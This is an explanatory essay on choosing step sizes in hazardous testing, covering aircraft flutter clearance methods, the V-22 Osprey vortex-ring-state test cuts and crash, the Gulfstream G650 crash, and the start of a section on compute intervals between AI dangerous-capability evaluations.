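where ζ is the damping ratio. At a ratio of 0.04, about 28% of the vibration remains after five cycles. At 0.01, 73% remains. At zero the vibration never dies away, and below zero it grows, which is flutter.

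Kehoe considers the acceleration in step 5 the most critical part of the cycle. Engineers can watch the raw sensor signals during it, but they get no new damping figures until the aircraft is steady again.

The X-56A, a remotely piloted NASA research aircraft, needed more checks than this at each speed. Its wings were flexible enough to flutter within its speed range, and its control system had to suppress the flutter. According to *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023), the team first gave the outer control surfaces a quick tap and required a damping ratio above 0.04. A pilot then checked the handling. Next, the team sent test signals through the controls to measure how close the control system was to instability, and more signals to build a model of the aircraft from the flight data. If the safety margins were too small, or looked likely to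 be at the next speed, engineers retuned the control system before going faster.

### What each point costs

A full flutter programme takes hundreds of measurements. Kehoe gives these counts for clearing the basic aircraft:

| Aircraft | Measurements |
|---|---|
| F-14 fighter | 489 sweeps |
| Gulfstream II ER business jet | 264 sweeps |
| Gulfstream III business jet | 177 sweeps |
| F-15 fighter | 132 sweeps and 156 dwells |

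In a dwell, the device shakes the aircraft at one frequency and then stops abruptly so engineers can watch the vibration decay. A test point may need several sweeps, such as one with the wings moving together and one with them moving in opposite directions, so these aircraft had fewer test points than sweeps.

The shaking itself takes little time. An F-14 sweep lasted 15 seconds, so all 489 sweeps would have taken about two hours. In the 1950s, a sweep on the YB-52 bomber took about seven minutes, so 489 would have taken about 57 hours. Most of the cost now comes from reaching each condition, holding it, analysing the data and flying again when the data are poor.

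Faster computers have reduced the time per test point, but Kehoe found that the total time for a programme had gone up because engineers analysed more data at each point and more sophisticated aircraft needed more points.

A small NASA experiment shows more clearly what each point requires. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, describes an 18-inch model wing that an F-15 carried into the air. The team wanted the wing to flutter so that they could compare predictions with the real flutter speed. At each point they recorded its response to turbulence for 30 seconds and to a sweep for 60 seconds. They recorded about 32 minutes of data at 21 points over four flights, which Tech Briefs, a NASA technology magazine, dates to April 2001. Six of the points gave no usable damping estimate because the sweep had not excited the important bending mode enough.

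The X-56A needed 31 flights to go from 60 to 120 knots. The team raised the speed in 10-knot steps until it was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed, then in 5-knot steps. If the switch came at 100 knots, that makes nine speeds, or more than three flights per speed. This figure is rough because some flights would have repeated speeds with different amounts of fuel. At the same rate, using 5-knot steps all the way would have added four speeds and about 14 flights.

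The number of days a test needs the aircraft depends heavily on when engineers analyze the data. If they can calculate damping during the flight, they can clear several speeds before landing. If they must wait until afterwards, as the X-56A team did for some of its control-system checks, each speed increase can require at least one more flight. But clearing speeds in flight leaves less time to notice a bad measurement. One of the sources Kehoe cites recommends estimating damping between flights.

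### Cheaper measurements that miss flutter

Testers can save money by using simpler ways to shake the aircraft, but these can make an unsafe speed look safe. In the simplest method, the pilot moves the controls sharply. This needs no special equipment, and each pulse is short. In a 1950s test, a crew checked a vertical tail with rudder pulses and found no flutter. They then used thrusters, small rockets that give the structure a sharp push, and these set off flutter 5 knots below a speed that had seemed safe with rudder pulses.

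The makers of the Transavia T-400, a light aircraft, had a similar problem in 1986. Pilots shook the aircraft with control pulses and otherwise relied on turbulence, and the tests found no flutter. On a later flight, rough weather shook it harder than the tests had, and the rudder and tail boom vibrated violently.

Turbulence is attractive because it shakes the whole aircraft at once and requires no installed exciter. In the 1950s, engineers on the P6M flying boat tried to use it to collect data during every minute of flight, so they would not need separate flutter test points. But turbulence is often too weak and mostly excites low-frequency modes, so teams need long recordings and may waste flight time looking for rough air. On an F-16XL, light to moderate turbulence excited only one mode well, while a vane on the wing excited all of them.

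Turbulence data on the F-16XL also gave lower damping estimates than the vane did. Underestimating damping errs on the safe side, though it may lead a team to take smaller steps than necessary. Failing to excite a mode at all is much worse, because flying more points with the same weak excitation will not reveal the mode.

### Why damping trends force small steps

Damping can stay nearly constant over a wide range of speeds and then fall sharply. Suppose a team measures damping ratios of 4.0%, 3.9% and 3.8% at 300, 325 and 350 knots. A straight line through those points puts the estimated limit, where damping reaches zero, at 1,300 knots. If the next two readings are 3.2% at 375 knots and 2.4% at 400, a line through those two puts it at 475. A team that trusted the first estimate and jumped from 350 to 500 knots would have flown past the limit.

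The model wing behaved much like this hypothetical example. Its damping showed no sign of flutter until the speed approached 350 knots, and flutter destroyed the wing at about 460. (These are equivalent airspeeds, which adjust for air density so that a given airspeed always corresponds to the same aerodynamic pressure.) Damping measurements from the first three-quarters of the speed range therefore provided almost no information about the limit.

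Engineers often fit a curve of the form

damping = c₀ + c₁V + c₂V²

where V is speed, and look for the speed at which it reaches zero. Three unknown coefficients need at least three good points. With steps of 50 knots from 350, the third point on the model wing would have been at 450 knots, only 10 below the speed that destroyed it. With steps of 10 knots, the third point would have been at 370.

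Some aircraft give much better warning. When the US Air Force tested a KC-135 with winglets (small upright surfaces at the wingtips), two vibration modes at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles per second gradually coupled as speed rose. Damping fell slowly enough for the team to stop in time. On an F-16 carrying missiles, fuel tanks and other stores, a straight-line extrapolation of damping came close to the speed at which steady oscillations began. Those oscillations stayed small, so the team could safely fly to zero damping and check the prediction.

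Kehoe nevertheless calls the usual extrapolation "questionable", because the trend can curve and stability can change within a few knots. In tests of the X-56A, the team briefly switched off flutter suppression to watch the aircraft's natural behaviour. About 2 knots past the flutter speed, the aircraft was already approaching its test limits by the third oscillation. Steps of 5 knots in that range were reasonable only because the control system could take over again.

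The fuel load alone also changed the X-56A's flutter speed by about 3 knots, from 111 knots with little fuel to 114 with full tanks. A 2-knot step would therefore have been hard to interpret unless the team controlled the fuel load as carefully as the speed.

### Using frequency as well as damping

The Zimmerman–Weissenburger method, from 1964, can give earlier warning because it also tracks the frequencies of the two modes that combine to cause flutter. In a common kind of flutter, the two frequencies move towards each other as speed rises, sometimes well before damping falls. The method combines everything into one number, F. Its formula is usually written in a long form, but it simplifies to

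F = 4β₁β₂ × [ ((ω₂² − ω₁²) / (2(β₁ + β₂)))² + (ω₁² + ω₂²)/2 + ((β₁ + β₂)/2)² ]

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the two frequencies and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two vibrations decay. F reaches zero when either vibration stops decaying. It also shrinks as the frequencies converge, even if both decay rates stay the same. Engineers fit a curve to F at the speeds they have tested and extend it to zero.

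On the X-56A, the method's prediction of the flutter speed was far off when the team had only low-speed data, but it was within 1 knot once they were 10 knots from flutter. That accuracy supports the team's choice to halve its steps at about that point, but it would not have justified a jump from 60 to 100 knots.

The model wing's frequencies barely converged until just before flutter, which may help explain why this method did badly on that wing at low speed. Poor data certainly contributed. The method is most useful when the frequencies change early and engineers can measure both modes clearly.

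### The flutterometer

The flutterometer starts with a mathematical model of the aircraft and uses flight data to estimate how wrong the model could be. Rick Lind and Martin Brenner developed it at NASA. A simplified version of the procedure is:

- Shake the aircraft and measure how strongly it responds at each frequency.
- Compare the result with the model's prediction.
- Let the model's properties vary by enough to cover the difference.
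- Find the lowest speed at which any version of the model within that range would flutter.

The result is a worst-case flutter speed, the lowest speed at which some error Δ, within the uncertainty the team has allowed for, makes the model unstable. This speed is close to the model's own prediction when the model and the data agree closely, and it falls as they diverge because the allowed errors grow.

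The flutterometer can permit larger steps at low speed because its prediction doesn't depend on damping having started to fall. In 1999, Tech Briefs reported a demonstration in a simulated F/A-18 test at Mach 1.2. The model had 10% errors in structural stiffness and assumed a full fuel load even as the simulated aircraft burned fuel. The uncorrected model predicted the wrong flutter conditions, but the flutterometer's predictions were conservative.

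A simulation is a fairly easy test because its designers chose the model's errors. Real flights also produce bad measurements. *Improved Flight Test Procedures for Flutter Clearance* reports that a wingtip excitation system on real F/A-18 flights worked well in many conditions but showed some anomalies. If the excitation fails to reveal a mode, the flutterometer cannot correct for it and uses the uncertainty the engineers assumed earlier.

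### Comparing the predictions with a real failure

Lind used the model wing to compare the flutterometer with four methods that rely only on flight data: damping extrapolation, the Zimmerman–Weissenburger method, an envelope method based on the shape of the decaying vibration, and a statistical model of the wing's response to turbulence.

The table shows the error in each predicted flutter speed, calculated from Lind's figures. Each column uses data from a single Mach number. A positive error is dangerous because it means the predicted flutter speed is higher than the reference value. A dash means the method gave no valid answer.

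| Method | Mach 0.55 | Mach 0.60 | Mach 0.65 | Mach 0.70 | Mach 0.75 | Mach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping extrapolation | +0.6% | −6.8% | – | −1.4% | – | +1.3% |
| Zimmerman–Weissenburger | – | – | – | – | +1.3% | −0.1% |
| Envelope | +10.9% | −1.3% | – | – | +0.6% | +1.5% |
| Turbulence model | −10.5% | +1.4% | +283% | −5.1% | −3.1% | +1.7% |
| Flutterometer | −1.2% | −1.1% | −1.1% | −1.1% | −1.3% | −2.2% |

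The flutterometer looks best because it always produced an estimate and never overestimated the flutter speed. But only the Mach 0.80 reference speed comes from an actual flutter event. Lind estimated the others partly from a model of the wing. The flutterometer also uses a wing model, so shared assumptions may partly explain why its error was a steady 1%. At Mach 0.80, its error was about twice as large, though still on the safe side.

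The other methods did well at Mach 0.80, close to the limit, but three of the four still put flutter 11 to 15 feet per second (about 6 to 9 knots) too high. A team that treated those predictions as exact could have lost an aircraft. The 283% error shows why a team should never choose its next step from a single low-speed prediction.

Lind also combined data from different Mach numbers, as a team might do when it increases speed at a constant altitude. The four data-only methods gave scattered predictions below 350 knots, then converged on the true flutter speed. The flutterometer's prediction was conservative from the start but barely changed after the first point, so more flying did not make it more accurate.

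Lind suggested combining the methods, using the flutterometer at low speed and relying more on flight data near the limit. For example, suppose the true flutter speed is 460 knots and the first worst-case estimate is 430. Going from 250 to 430 knots in 10-knot steps takes 18 increases. Starting with two 50-knot steps and then using 10-knot steps would take ten, or eight fewer. This reduction is hypothetical, because Lind compared the accuracy of the methods and did not count flights saved.

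The conservative estimate also makes the last 30 knots in that example harder to use, because the team would have to test beyond its worst-case prediction or improve the model. Many programmes can avoid this because they don't need to find the exact flutter speed. Tech Briefs describes a 15% margin for error where damping trends suggest that flutter may be near. With that margin, a prediction 2% too low reduces the cleared speed by about 2%, which usually matters little for an aircraft that doesn't need to fly so fast.

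Engineers still have to check a model against a real aircraft at some point. *Seeking the Proper Balance Between Simulation and Flight Test* (1999), a position paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), calls both simulation and flight testing essential. The flutter results support that view, since the model was most useful where flight data gave little information, and flight data were most useful where the model's predictions were too cautious.

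### Taking data while accelerating

Testing can also take less time if the pilot accelerates steadily instead of holding each speed, while engineers calculate frequency and damping from short stretches of data. One run could replace many separate test points, and engineers would have damping figures during the acceleration, which Kehoe considered the most dangerous part of the usual cycle.

*Expanding a flutter envelope using accelerated flight data* (2000) used calculations and F-16 simulations to argue that normal acceleration barely changes how the structure vibrates, and compared the results with flight data. In *Expanding a Flutter Envelope Using Data From Accelerating Flight*, Harris (2004) extended this work with the F-16 and found that acceleration changed frequency and damping, but too little to matter. Engineers could measure both if they used windows of data short enough that the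 aircraft's condition stayed nearly constant.

Harris also concluded that data from lower speeds could predict the vibration at higher ones, and that a team could end the run before the aircraft became unstable. He said the prediction worked "at least" in principle. That claim matters most for safety, but it is weaker than his answer about the effect of acceleration.

Accelerating flight still has a step size, although nobody chooses it as a separate test point. It is the speed gained before the team can act on a measurement:

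effective step = acceleration × (length of data window + time to analyse + time to react)

Suppose the aircraft gains 1 knot per second, each window lasts four seconds, the analysis takes three, and the pilot needs two to respond. By the time the pilot responds, the aircraft has gained 9 knots since the window opened. In four seconds, a mode at 3 cycles per second completes only 12 cycles. A longer window would give a steadier damping estimate, but the aircraft would gain more speed before the pilot responded.

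Halving the acceleration cuts the effective step to 4.5 knots. The run takes twice as long but may still be much quicker than stopping every few knots. Accelerating from 300 to 400 knots at half a knot per second takes just over three minutes. Holding speed at 11 points, one every 10 knots, would take more than 16 minutes at the 90 seconds per point that the model wing needed, not counting the time to move between points.

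Accelerating runs are easiest to justify where damping changes slowly. If damping can collapse within 2 or 3 knots, a 4.5-knot delay is too long. A sensible programme could use accelerating runs far below the predicted limit and return to held points near it, much as accelerated titration returns to full cohorts.

### Design of experiments

Flutter methods mostly help testers decide how far they can go next. Design of experiments is a statistical method for choosing which combinations of conditions to test, and it reduces the number of test points needed when several quantities matter at once.

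Suppose a team wants to know how speed, altitude and flap setting affect an aircraft's handling, with five values of each. Testing every combination takes 125 points. Changing one factor at a time from a central condition takes only 13, but then the team cannot tell whether, say, flaps matter more at low speed. A central composite design can detect such interactions with 15 points. Eight are corner points, which cover every combination of a low and a high value of each factor. Six have one factor further out than the corners and the others at their central values, and one is in the centre.

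Engineers can then fit a model that includes each factor, its square and the interactions between pairs. For three factors, that model has ten coefficients, so 15 points are more than enough to estimate them. Most programmes also repeat some points to measure how much results vary by chance.

*Application of Design of Experiments to Flight Test* (Tucker et al., 2008) compared five sets of test points for one real programme. One was the usual survey chosen by subject experts. Another expanded the experts' choices into a fine, balanced grid, and the other three were versions of the central composite design. The statistical designs generally gave a similar understanding of the aircraft with 50 to 80% fewer flight-test resources, such as flight hours.

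This is a large saving, but it comes from one programme and can't be assumed to hold for others. It also depends on which points the expert survey would have included. If experts already choose their points well, statistical methods can remove fewer of them.

The Air Force has used the method widely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Edwards Tries New Test Method on C-17* describes a test of oscillations that pilots can cause by over-correcting. Three pilots flew three manoeuvres with two flap settings and more than one version of the flight controls. The full set would have 36 combinations if there were two versions. Hutto and Simpson (2012), in *Systems Engineering*, credit guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office in October 2010 with raising the standard for test planning. By 2022, Hutto was responsible for making designed experiments the main method for several hundred tests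 a year at the 96th Test Wing in Florida (Hutto, 2022, *Wanted*).

In a recent helicopter-noise campaign, the US Army and NASA flew three statistical designs alongside a traditional one-factor-at-a-time plan. *Design of Experiments Development for Rotorcraft Acoustic Flight Testing* (2025) describes extra points they planned in order to check the models' predictions between the tested conditions. The campaign is therefore a good test of the method, but flying all four plans takes more time than flying one. Any saving would come in later programmes that need only the best design.

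Design of experiments is harder to use for expanding a flight envelope. It works best when the team can safely fly every planned point, in random order, so that changes in weather or pilot skill don't line up with one of the test factors. But build-up requires flying the most hazardous points last. A central composite design also puts many of its points at the corners or edges, which may be where nobody yet knows whether the aircraft is safe.

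The fitted model can also be misleading, because a curve with only squared and interaction terms changes smoothly, and a sudden loss of damping between a few widely spaced points could go undetected. A team exploring a hazardous limit therefore has a good reason to change one factor at a time. If damping falls after only speed is increased, the engineers know what caused it and what to reverse.

A reasonable compromise is to expand the envelope by build-up and use statistical designs to choose test points inside each newly cleared region. This removes points that add little information, whereas the V-22 tiltrotor program cut tests to save money and time.

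### When a smaller step is more dangerous

Build-up also fails if the team misjudges which points are more dangerous, as with slow rolls in the T-6B and throttle movements in the T-38C. Jespersen, a US Navy test pilot instructor, argues that besides the numbers that define each point, planners should consider how hard the point is to fly and where the aircraft will be when it ends.

The T-6B also makes low-load turns surprisingly difficult. In a wind-up turn, the pilot gradually tightens the turn to increase the load. At low altitude and full power, the aircraft has so much spare thrust that a gentle turn may require a steep climb to keep the speed from rising, while a tighter turn at a higher load may stay level with the horizon. In the gentle turn, the aircraft can quickly leave the planned test conditions or end up in an unusual attitude.

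The gentler turn has a lower planned load but is harder to fly. Starting with it could therefore add risk, and it could also cost more, because a pilot who drifts outside the permitted conditions has to fly the point again.

Practice at low speed can even prepare a pilot badly for higher speeds. The T-38C's nose responds sluggishly when the aircraft is slow, so pilots may learn to make large, quick stick movements. At high speed the controls are extremely sensitive, and the same movements could overload the aircraft. Jespersen suggests that starting faster and slowing down may be safer, since pilots would learn small movements first.

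Jespersen's advice is based on experience with two aircraft whose handling is well known, and he gives no accident rates. Applying it to flutter tests would be risky, because a higher speed at the same altitude usually brings the structure closer to its limit. For handling tests, though, planners can try both orders in a simulator before the first flight and choose the one that leaves the pilot more room to recover.

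## Flight tests cut for cost and schedule

A test team can drop a test point because it already has the answer from earlier flights or from a model that has proved accurate, or because the programme is late. Managers can defend either decision as sensible. The US military had a dispute over cuts like these after a V-22 Osprey crashed in April 2000 and killed 19 Marines.

The V-22 is a transport aircraft with a large rotor, called a proprotor, at each wingtip. The rotors sit on nacelles, engine pods that point up for takeoff and landing and tilt forward for cruising. It can therefore land like a helicopter but fly about twice as fast as the one the Marine Corps wanted it to replace.

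### Vortex ring state

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks steeply with little forward speed, it descends into that air, and the rotor draws some of it back in and loses lift. Adding power, a natural response to sinking too fast, makes the loss worse. This condition is called vortex ring state, and helicopter pilots escape it by flying forward into undisturbed air.

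The danger arises when the aircraft sinks at close to the speed of the air its rotor is pushing down. In a hover, that speed is roughly

v = √(W / (2ρA))

where W is the aircraft's weight, A is the total area its rotors sweep, and ρ is the density of the air. Lewis, a reporter for *Flight International*, puts the V-22's weight at 97 kg for each square metre of rotor area. That makes v about 20 metres per second at sea level, or 3,900 feet per minute. For a helicopter with half as much weight per square metre, v is about 2,700 feet per minute. The V-22 should therefore be able to sink faster than many helicopters before it gets into trouble, although the trouble can start well below v.

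Losing lift this way is more dangerous in a V-22 than in a helicopter. A helicopter usually shakes and then drops, which near the ground may cause only a hard landing. In a V-22, one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it, so the aircraft rolls sharply towards the side that lost lift and its nose falls. Near the ground, the pilot may have no room to recover.

### From 103 test conditions to 33

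The V-22's development flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress. The aircraft needed modifications and much unplanned maintenance, and new test requirements kept appearing. Managers tried to catch up by running several tests at once, lengthening the intervals between maintenance, using simulators and removing tests from the plan.

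The plan for testing the flight control system's flying qualities, which included vortex ring state, originally had 103 test conditions. Managers cut it to 49, and the team flew only 33 of those. The 16 they left out were at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavily loaded aircraft. GAO does not say how many of the 70 unflown conditions would have tested vortex ring state.

Simulators could not replace the flight tests that were cut. The Navy's operational testers reported that the contractor's simulator did not reproduce the loss of control that can follow a fast descent.

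The Secretary of Defense appointed the Panel to Review the V-22 Program after a second fatal crash in December 2000. The panel reported that the flight manual warned pilots not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute when flying slower than 40 knots. To check that this limit was safe, test pilots flew ten test points below 40 knots, seven of them at descent rates above 800 feet per minute. The fastest descent was 1,700 feet per minute, at a forward speed of 8 knots.

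The team preparing the operational evaluation, the next round of tests, said it could work within the 800-foot limit. The Naval Air Systems Command, which ran the programme, then chose not to look for the point where vortex ring state began or for any warning signs. In drug-trial terms, the testers had given about twice the intended dose and seen no harm, but had not learned what harm would look like.

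### The crash at Marana

On the night of 8 April 2000, V-22s taking part in the operational evaluation approached a small airport at Marana, Arizona. Gross (2004), in *Dispelling the Myth of the MV-22*, reports that the lead aircraft was almost 2,000 feet higher than planned when it began to slow for landing. It also had a tailwind, so its pilot descended unusually steeply.

The second aircraft started slowing down 11 seconds after the leader and had trouble staying behind it. It climbed briefly, then sank at more than 3,900 feet per minute as the pilot tried to get back into position. At about 300 feet it was still sinking at more than 2,000 feet per minute, with a forward speed of about 40 knots according to the Panel and less than 30 according to Gross. It then rolled to the right and hit the ground upside down. Even if it had stayed level, at that rate of descent it would have reached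 the ground about nine seconds after passing 300 feet.

Military investigators concluded that the slow, steep descent had most likely put the aircraft into vortex ring state, stalled its rotor blades, or both. They also blamed the lead crew's poor coordination.

The pilots had exceeded the manual's limit by a factor of at least two and a half, but the manual had not prepared them well. It did not discuss vortex ring state. The Panel found the 800-foot warning under "settling with power", which in the Navy means that the engines can't supply enough power. Navy pilots call vortex ring state "power settling". In the Army and Air Force the two terms are swapped, and the engineer who wrote the warning had learned to fly in the Army.

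The limit was also hard to follow. The airspeed indicator was unreliable below 40 knots, and the V-22 could start sinking very quickly. When pilots in a simulator pulled the power lever all the way back, the aircraft went from level flight to descending at more than 3,000 feet per minute within three seconds.

Engineers had known about the hazard for years. A 1995 safety record rated a loss of rotor thrust as potentially catastrophic but unlikely. It listed "Training" as the way to control the risk and did not mention that the aircraft might roll.

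### Did the cuts cause the crash?

GAO said the missing flight tests would have taught the V-22 programme a lot about the conditions in which the aircraft could suddenly lose control.

Programme officials rejected the suggestion that the cuts had contributed. They told Lewis that the original plan had covered every contingency and that, like any test plan, it had changed as data came in. One official called the amount of testing "a reasonable judgement". Investigators had found that the aircraft was descending far faster than its manual allowed.

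The first part of that defence doesn't fit GAO's briefing papers, which state that managers reduced the tests for "cost and schedule recovery". Officials may have had data that made some test points unnecessary, but Lewis quotes nobody who identified such data, and it is hard to see what could have replaced the 16 heavy-aircraft test points.

The officials' claim that those 16 points would not have revealed the danger is better supported. If the team had flown them at the same descent rates as the other low-speed tests, up to 1,700 feet per minute, the aircraft probably would not have entered vortex ring state. In the first tests after the crash, pilots fully entered that state seven times, always at 2,600 feet per minute or more. Extra weight also makes the rotors push air down faster, so a heavy aircraft has to descend faster to catch up with that air.

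The decision to stop at 1,700 feet per minute therefore probably mattered more than the 16 missing points. The Navy's operational testers said incomplete testing at high descent rates was one reason the manual did not warn pilots properly. The Pentagon's test office said people knew vortex ring state was possible in the V-22 but did not expect the roll. A pilot who expects nothing worse than a hard landing has less reason to abandon a bad approach than one who knows the aircraft may roll over.

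A better manual might not have saved this crew, who were flying at night and trying to keep their place behind an aircraft that was itself descending too fast. The cuts are best seen as a contributing factor, because they left the pilots knowing less about a danger that they then flew into by exceeding a limit.

### What the later tests cost and found

The Navy started a proper search for the boundary within two and a half months of the crash. The search had to stop in December 2000, when the fleet was grounded after a hydraulic leak and a software fault caused another V-22 to crash, killing four Marines. Flying resumed in May 2002 and the descent tests in November. Carroll reports in *V-22 Starts High Rate of Descent Testing* that the team flew 13 test points in two flights on the first day.

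Gross, who directed the government's side of the flight tests from August 2002, puts the total at 62 flights and 104 flight hours over 14 months. The V-22 had already flown about 2,800 hours of development tests, so finding the boundary added less than 4% to the flight hours but much more to the schedule.

The testing took so long partly because each control movement at each combination of speed and descent rate needed its own descent. The team started each descent at about 8,000 feet and collected data down to 7,000 feet, which takes 30 seconds at 2,000 feet per minute. They increased the descent rate in steps of 500 feet per minute and worked from higher forward speeds to lower ones. One pilot flew every point. The team also had to install a new sensor that could measure airspeed down to 10 knots.

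The tests eventually went beyond 5,600 feet per minute and established several things that pilots had not known:

- Above 40 knots, vortex ring state did not occur at any descent rate.
- The aircraft rolled over to one side 12 times, eight times to the right and four to the left. The pilots could not tell in advance which way it would go.
- Vibration and noise increased slightly near the boundary, but not reliably enough to warn of a roll.
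- Tilting the nacelles forward for two seconds took the rotors out of vortex ring state almost at once.
- Manoeuvring delayed the roll. After the crash, the Pentagon's test office had feared that turning the aircraft might trigger one, and the Navy had told pilots to keep such movements small.

The results support the officials' account of where the boundary lay. In early 2003, Lewis reported that the aircraft had entered vortex ring state while descending at 2,000 feet per minute at 16 knots, and had rolled at 2,500 to 4,000 feet per minute between 30 and 40 knots. Even the lowest of these descent rates is two and a half times the manual's limit. DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey*, the Pentagon test office's review for 2003, found that the boundary closely matched computer predictions and that the V-22 had more margin than other rotorcraft. The 2004 edition noted that engineers had made broadly accurate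 predictions early in development.

The officials were right that an 800-foot limit was safe for a pilot who obeyed it. But nobody could be sure of the predictions until someone had flown close to the boundary. The predictions also did not cover how little warning pilots would get or how to recover, which a crew in trouble most needed to know.

At the rate seen in the simulator, the V-22 could go from 800 to 2,600 feet per minute in about two seconds, even though FlightGlobal later reported that the buffer between the limit and the boundary gives a "huge margin" of safety. Only the flight tests could show how badly the aircraft needed an added warning, because it gave so little itself. Engineers added a red "sink" message and a voice alarm that come on when the pilot exceeds the limit, before the aircraft reaches the boundary.

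### Why managers put off hard tests

GAO had reviewed many weapons programmes and thought that the way the Pentagon used tests gave managers a reason to postpone difficult ones and say little about bad results. If an aircraft failed a test, its programme looked less attractive and could lose funding.

This incentive most strongly discourages the tests that engineers need most. Engineers will usually learn far more from a test with a 40% chance of exposing a serious fault than from one with a 2% chance, but the first test is also twenty times as likely to give the programme's opponents a reason to cut its budget.

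The V-22's managers had good reason to worry about opponents. In 1989, a month after the first flight, the Secretary of Defense decided the aircraft was unaffordable and stopped requesting money to develop it. The program survived because Congress kept funding it. The Navy planned to decide in December 2000 whether to begin full-rate production.

The Panel reached a similar conclusion to GAO's. It described Pentagon testing as largely a "report card" that could lead to cuts or cancellation, and said that programmes no longer did enough testing simply to explore a design. It also said that the V-22 had no financial reserve and that getting extra money took about two years. When something went wrong, cutting back the remaining tests was one of the few ways managers could save time or money quickly.

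Neither body showed that any V-22 manager dropped the descent tests for fear of the results. Delays and a lack of money are enough to explain the cuts. Fear of failure may help explain why managers cut these tests in particular, but that is a guess.

After the crashes, the Navy delayed the schedule rather than cut tests. Each block of testing could start only when the team had finished the tests it depended on. To pay for this, the Panel proposed temporarily cutting production to the minimum and spending the savings on development. A NASA panel that reviewed the aircraft for the Navy also wanted more test aircraft, staff and money, according to AIN's *Rotorcraft Update* (2008).

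### The Gulfstream G650

Private companies can face similar pressure. Gulfstream wanted US regulators to certify its new G650 business jet by the third quarter of 2011. On 2 April that year, a crew in Roswell, New Mexico, was testing takeoffs with one engine reduced to idle. The right wing stalled as the jet left the ground, and the wingtip hit the runway. The aircraft slid into a concrete structure and burned, killing both pilots and both flight test engineers.

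The US accident report, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (NTSB, 2012), explains the background. Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off in 6,000 feet. To do that, the jet had to be at or near a target speed when it reached a height of 35 feet, but it kept arriving too fast. Gulfstream had set the target speeds using a method from an earlier aircraft, and they were too low for the G650 to achieve.

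The test team kept changing how the pilot raised the nose instead of finding out why the plane was exceeding its target takeoff speeds. On the day of the accident, the 11 takeoffs before the last one were 4 to 12 knots over target, and the pilot responded by pausing for less and less time at the planned nose angle before pulling up further.

The changes from one takeoff to the next were small, but the team was wrong about where the limit was. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and near the ground this happens at a smaller angle than higher up. Gulfstream expected the G650 to stall at 13.1 degrees and set the stall warning to come on at 12.3. The wing stalled at 11.2, so the crew got no warning. Some weeks earlier, engineers had raised the warning threshold by the equivalent of 0.7 degrees because alarms were interrupting the tests. Even at the old setting of 11.6 degrees,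 the warning would have come too late.

Gulfstream already had data that could have corrected the estimate. The jet had rolled unexpectedly just after takeoff in November 2010 and again in March 2011. The team blamed the first roll on the pilot raising the nose too far, and the second on a sideways disturbance made worse because a stabilising system was switched off. After the crash, investigators and Gulfstream analysed the two flights and found that the right wing had stalled both times, at about 11.6 and 11.0 degrees.

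The US Naval Test Pilot School teaches crews to stop when a test point gives an unexpected result and to continue only once they can explain it. Gulfstream's crew repeated the test immediately after the first roll.

The NTSB concluded that schedule pressure, combined with weak technical oversight, probably contributed to the superficial reviews of both rolls. Gulfstream gave up time to think between test points to keep to its schedule, and a count of completed points would not show that loss. The time saved was small compared with the delay that followed. Gulfstream suspended this part of its testing for the rest of 2011, and regulators certified the jet in September 2012, about a year later than planned.

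### Telling a redundant point from an abandoned one

A good reason for dropping a test point should leave evidence that someone outside the programme can check. The table lists some of this evidence and compares it with the V-22 record.

| What to check | If data made the point redundant | The V-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | It names the results that answer the question | It cites cost and schedule |
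| Timing | The decision follows those results | Managers revised the plan repeatedly after falling behind |
| Position in the plan | The team has flown points on both sides | The 16 points were all at high weight, at the edge of the plan |
| Substitute | The model has worked in the same kind of flight | The simulator did not reproduce the loss of control |
| Limits for users | The manual rules out untested conditions and explains the danger | The manual gave a limit but did not explain the danger |

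The timing is particularly useful because it is hard to invent afterwards. Anyone can write a technical reason for deleting a test once the schedule has forced the deletion, but the results cited to justify it must already have existed on the day of the decision.

Engineers can estimate the result of a skipped test much more safely when the test falls between two known points than when it lies beyond the last one, where the aircraft's behaviour may change suddenly, as with flutter.

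An outsider can also check whether managers cut hazardous test points more often than others. Suppose a plan has 100 test points, the team rated 20 of them hazardous, and managers drop 30. If hazard played no part in the choice, about six of the 30 should be hazardous. If 15 are, managers should have to explain why.

A programme can have a good reason to leave out a test, because some tests are too dangerous to fly. DOT&E accepted that crews could not practise V-22 landings all the way to the ground with both engines out. Limited tests at altitude suggested that the aircraft could not reliably land safely that way, and the Navy told pilots to use a different emergency procedure. A programme that leaves out a test for this reason should treat the danger as real and plan around it.

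One cut in the V-22's later descent tests also passes these checks. At first, the team flew extra climbs to measure the wind before each descent. It dropped them once the new sensor could measure low airspeeds directly, which made the climbs unnecessary.

None of these checks would have caught the problem at Gulfstream, because the team was flying its planned points. To catch it, an outsider would have needed a list of unexpected results showing what the team thought had caused each one, who had reviewed the explanation, and whether testing had stopped in the meantime. Gulfstream had thoroughly investigated similar rolls on two earlier jets. Its chief test pilot told the NTSB that this might have been partly because the FAA took part in those flights.

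## The size of the step between AI evaluations

Doctors measure a step in milligrams, and test pilots measure one in knots or feet per minute. AI developers have no obvious unit, because nobody can choose exactly how capable a new model will be. They can choose its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, and more compute usually produces a more capable model. Several developers therefore defined their steps in compute and would run evaluations each time compute increased by a set multiple. These evaluations test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

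### Fourfold steps and a sixfold buffer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set the most discussed interval between evaluations. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a model trained with it counts as having used twice its actual compute.

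Anthropic also promised an evaluation every three months to catch improvements from better tools and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material).

The policy was concerned mainly with overshoot, in which a model becomes dangerous before anyone has checked it. This could happen because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time. To prevent it, Anthropic tried to design tests that would give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

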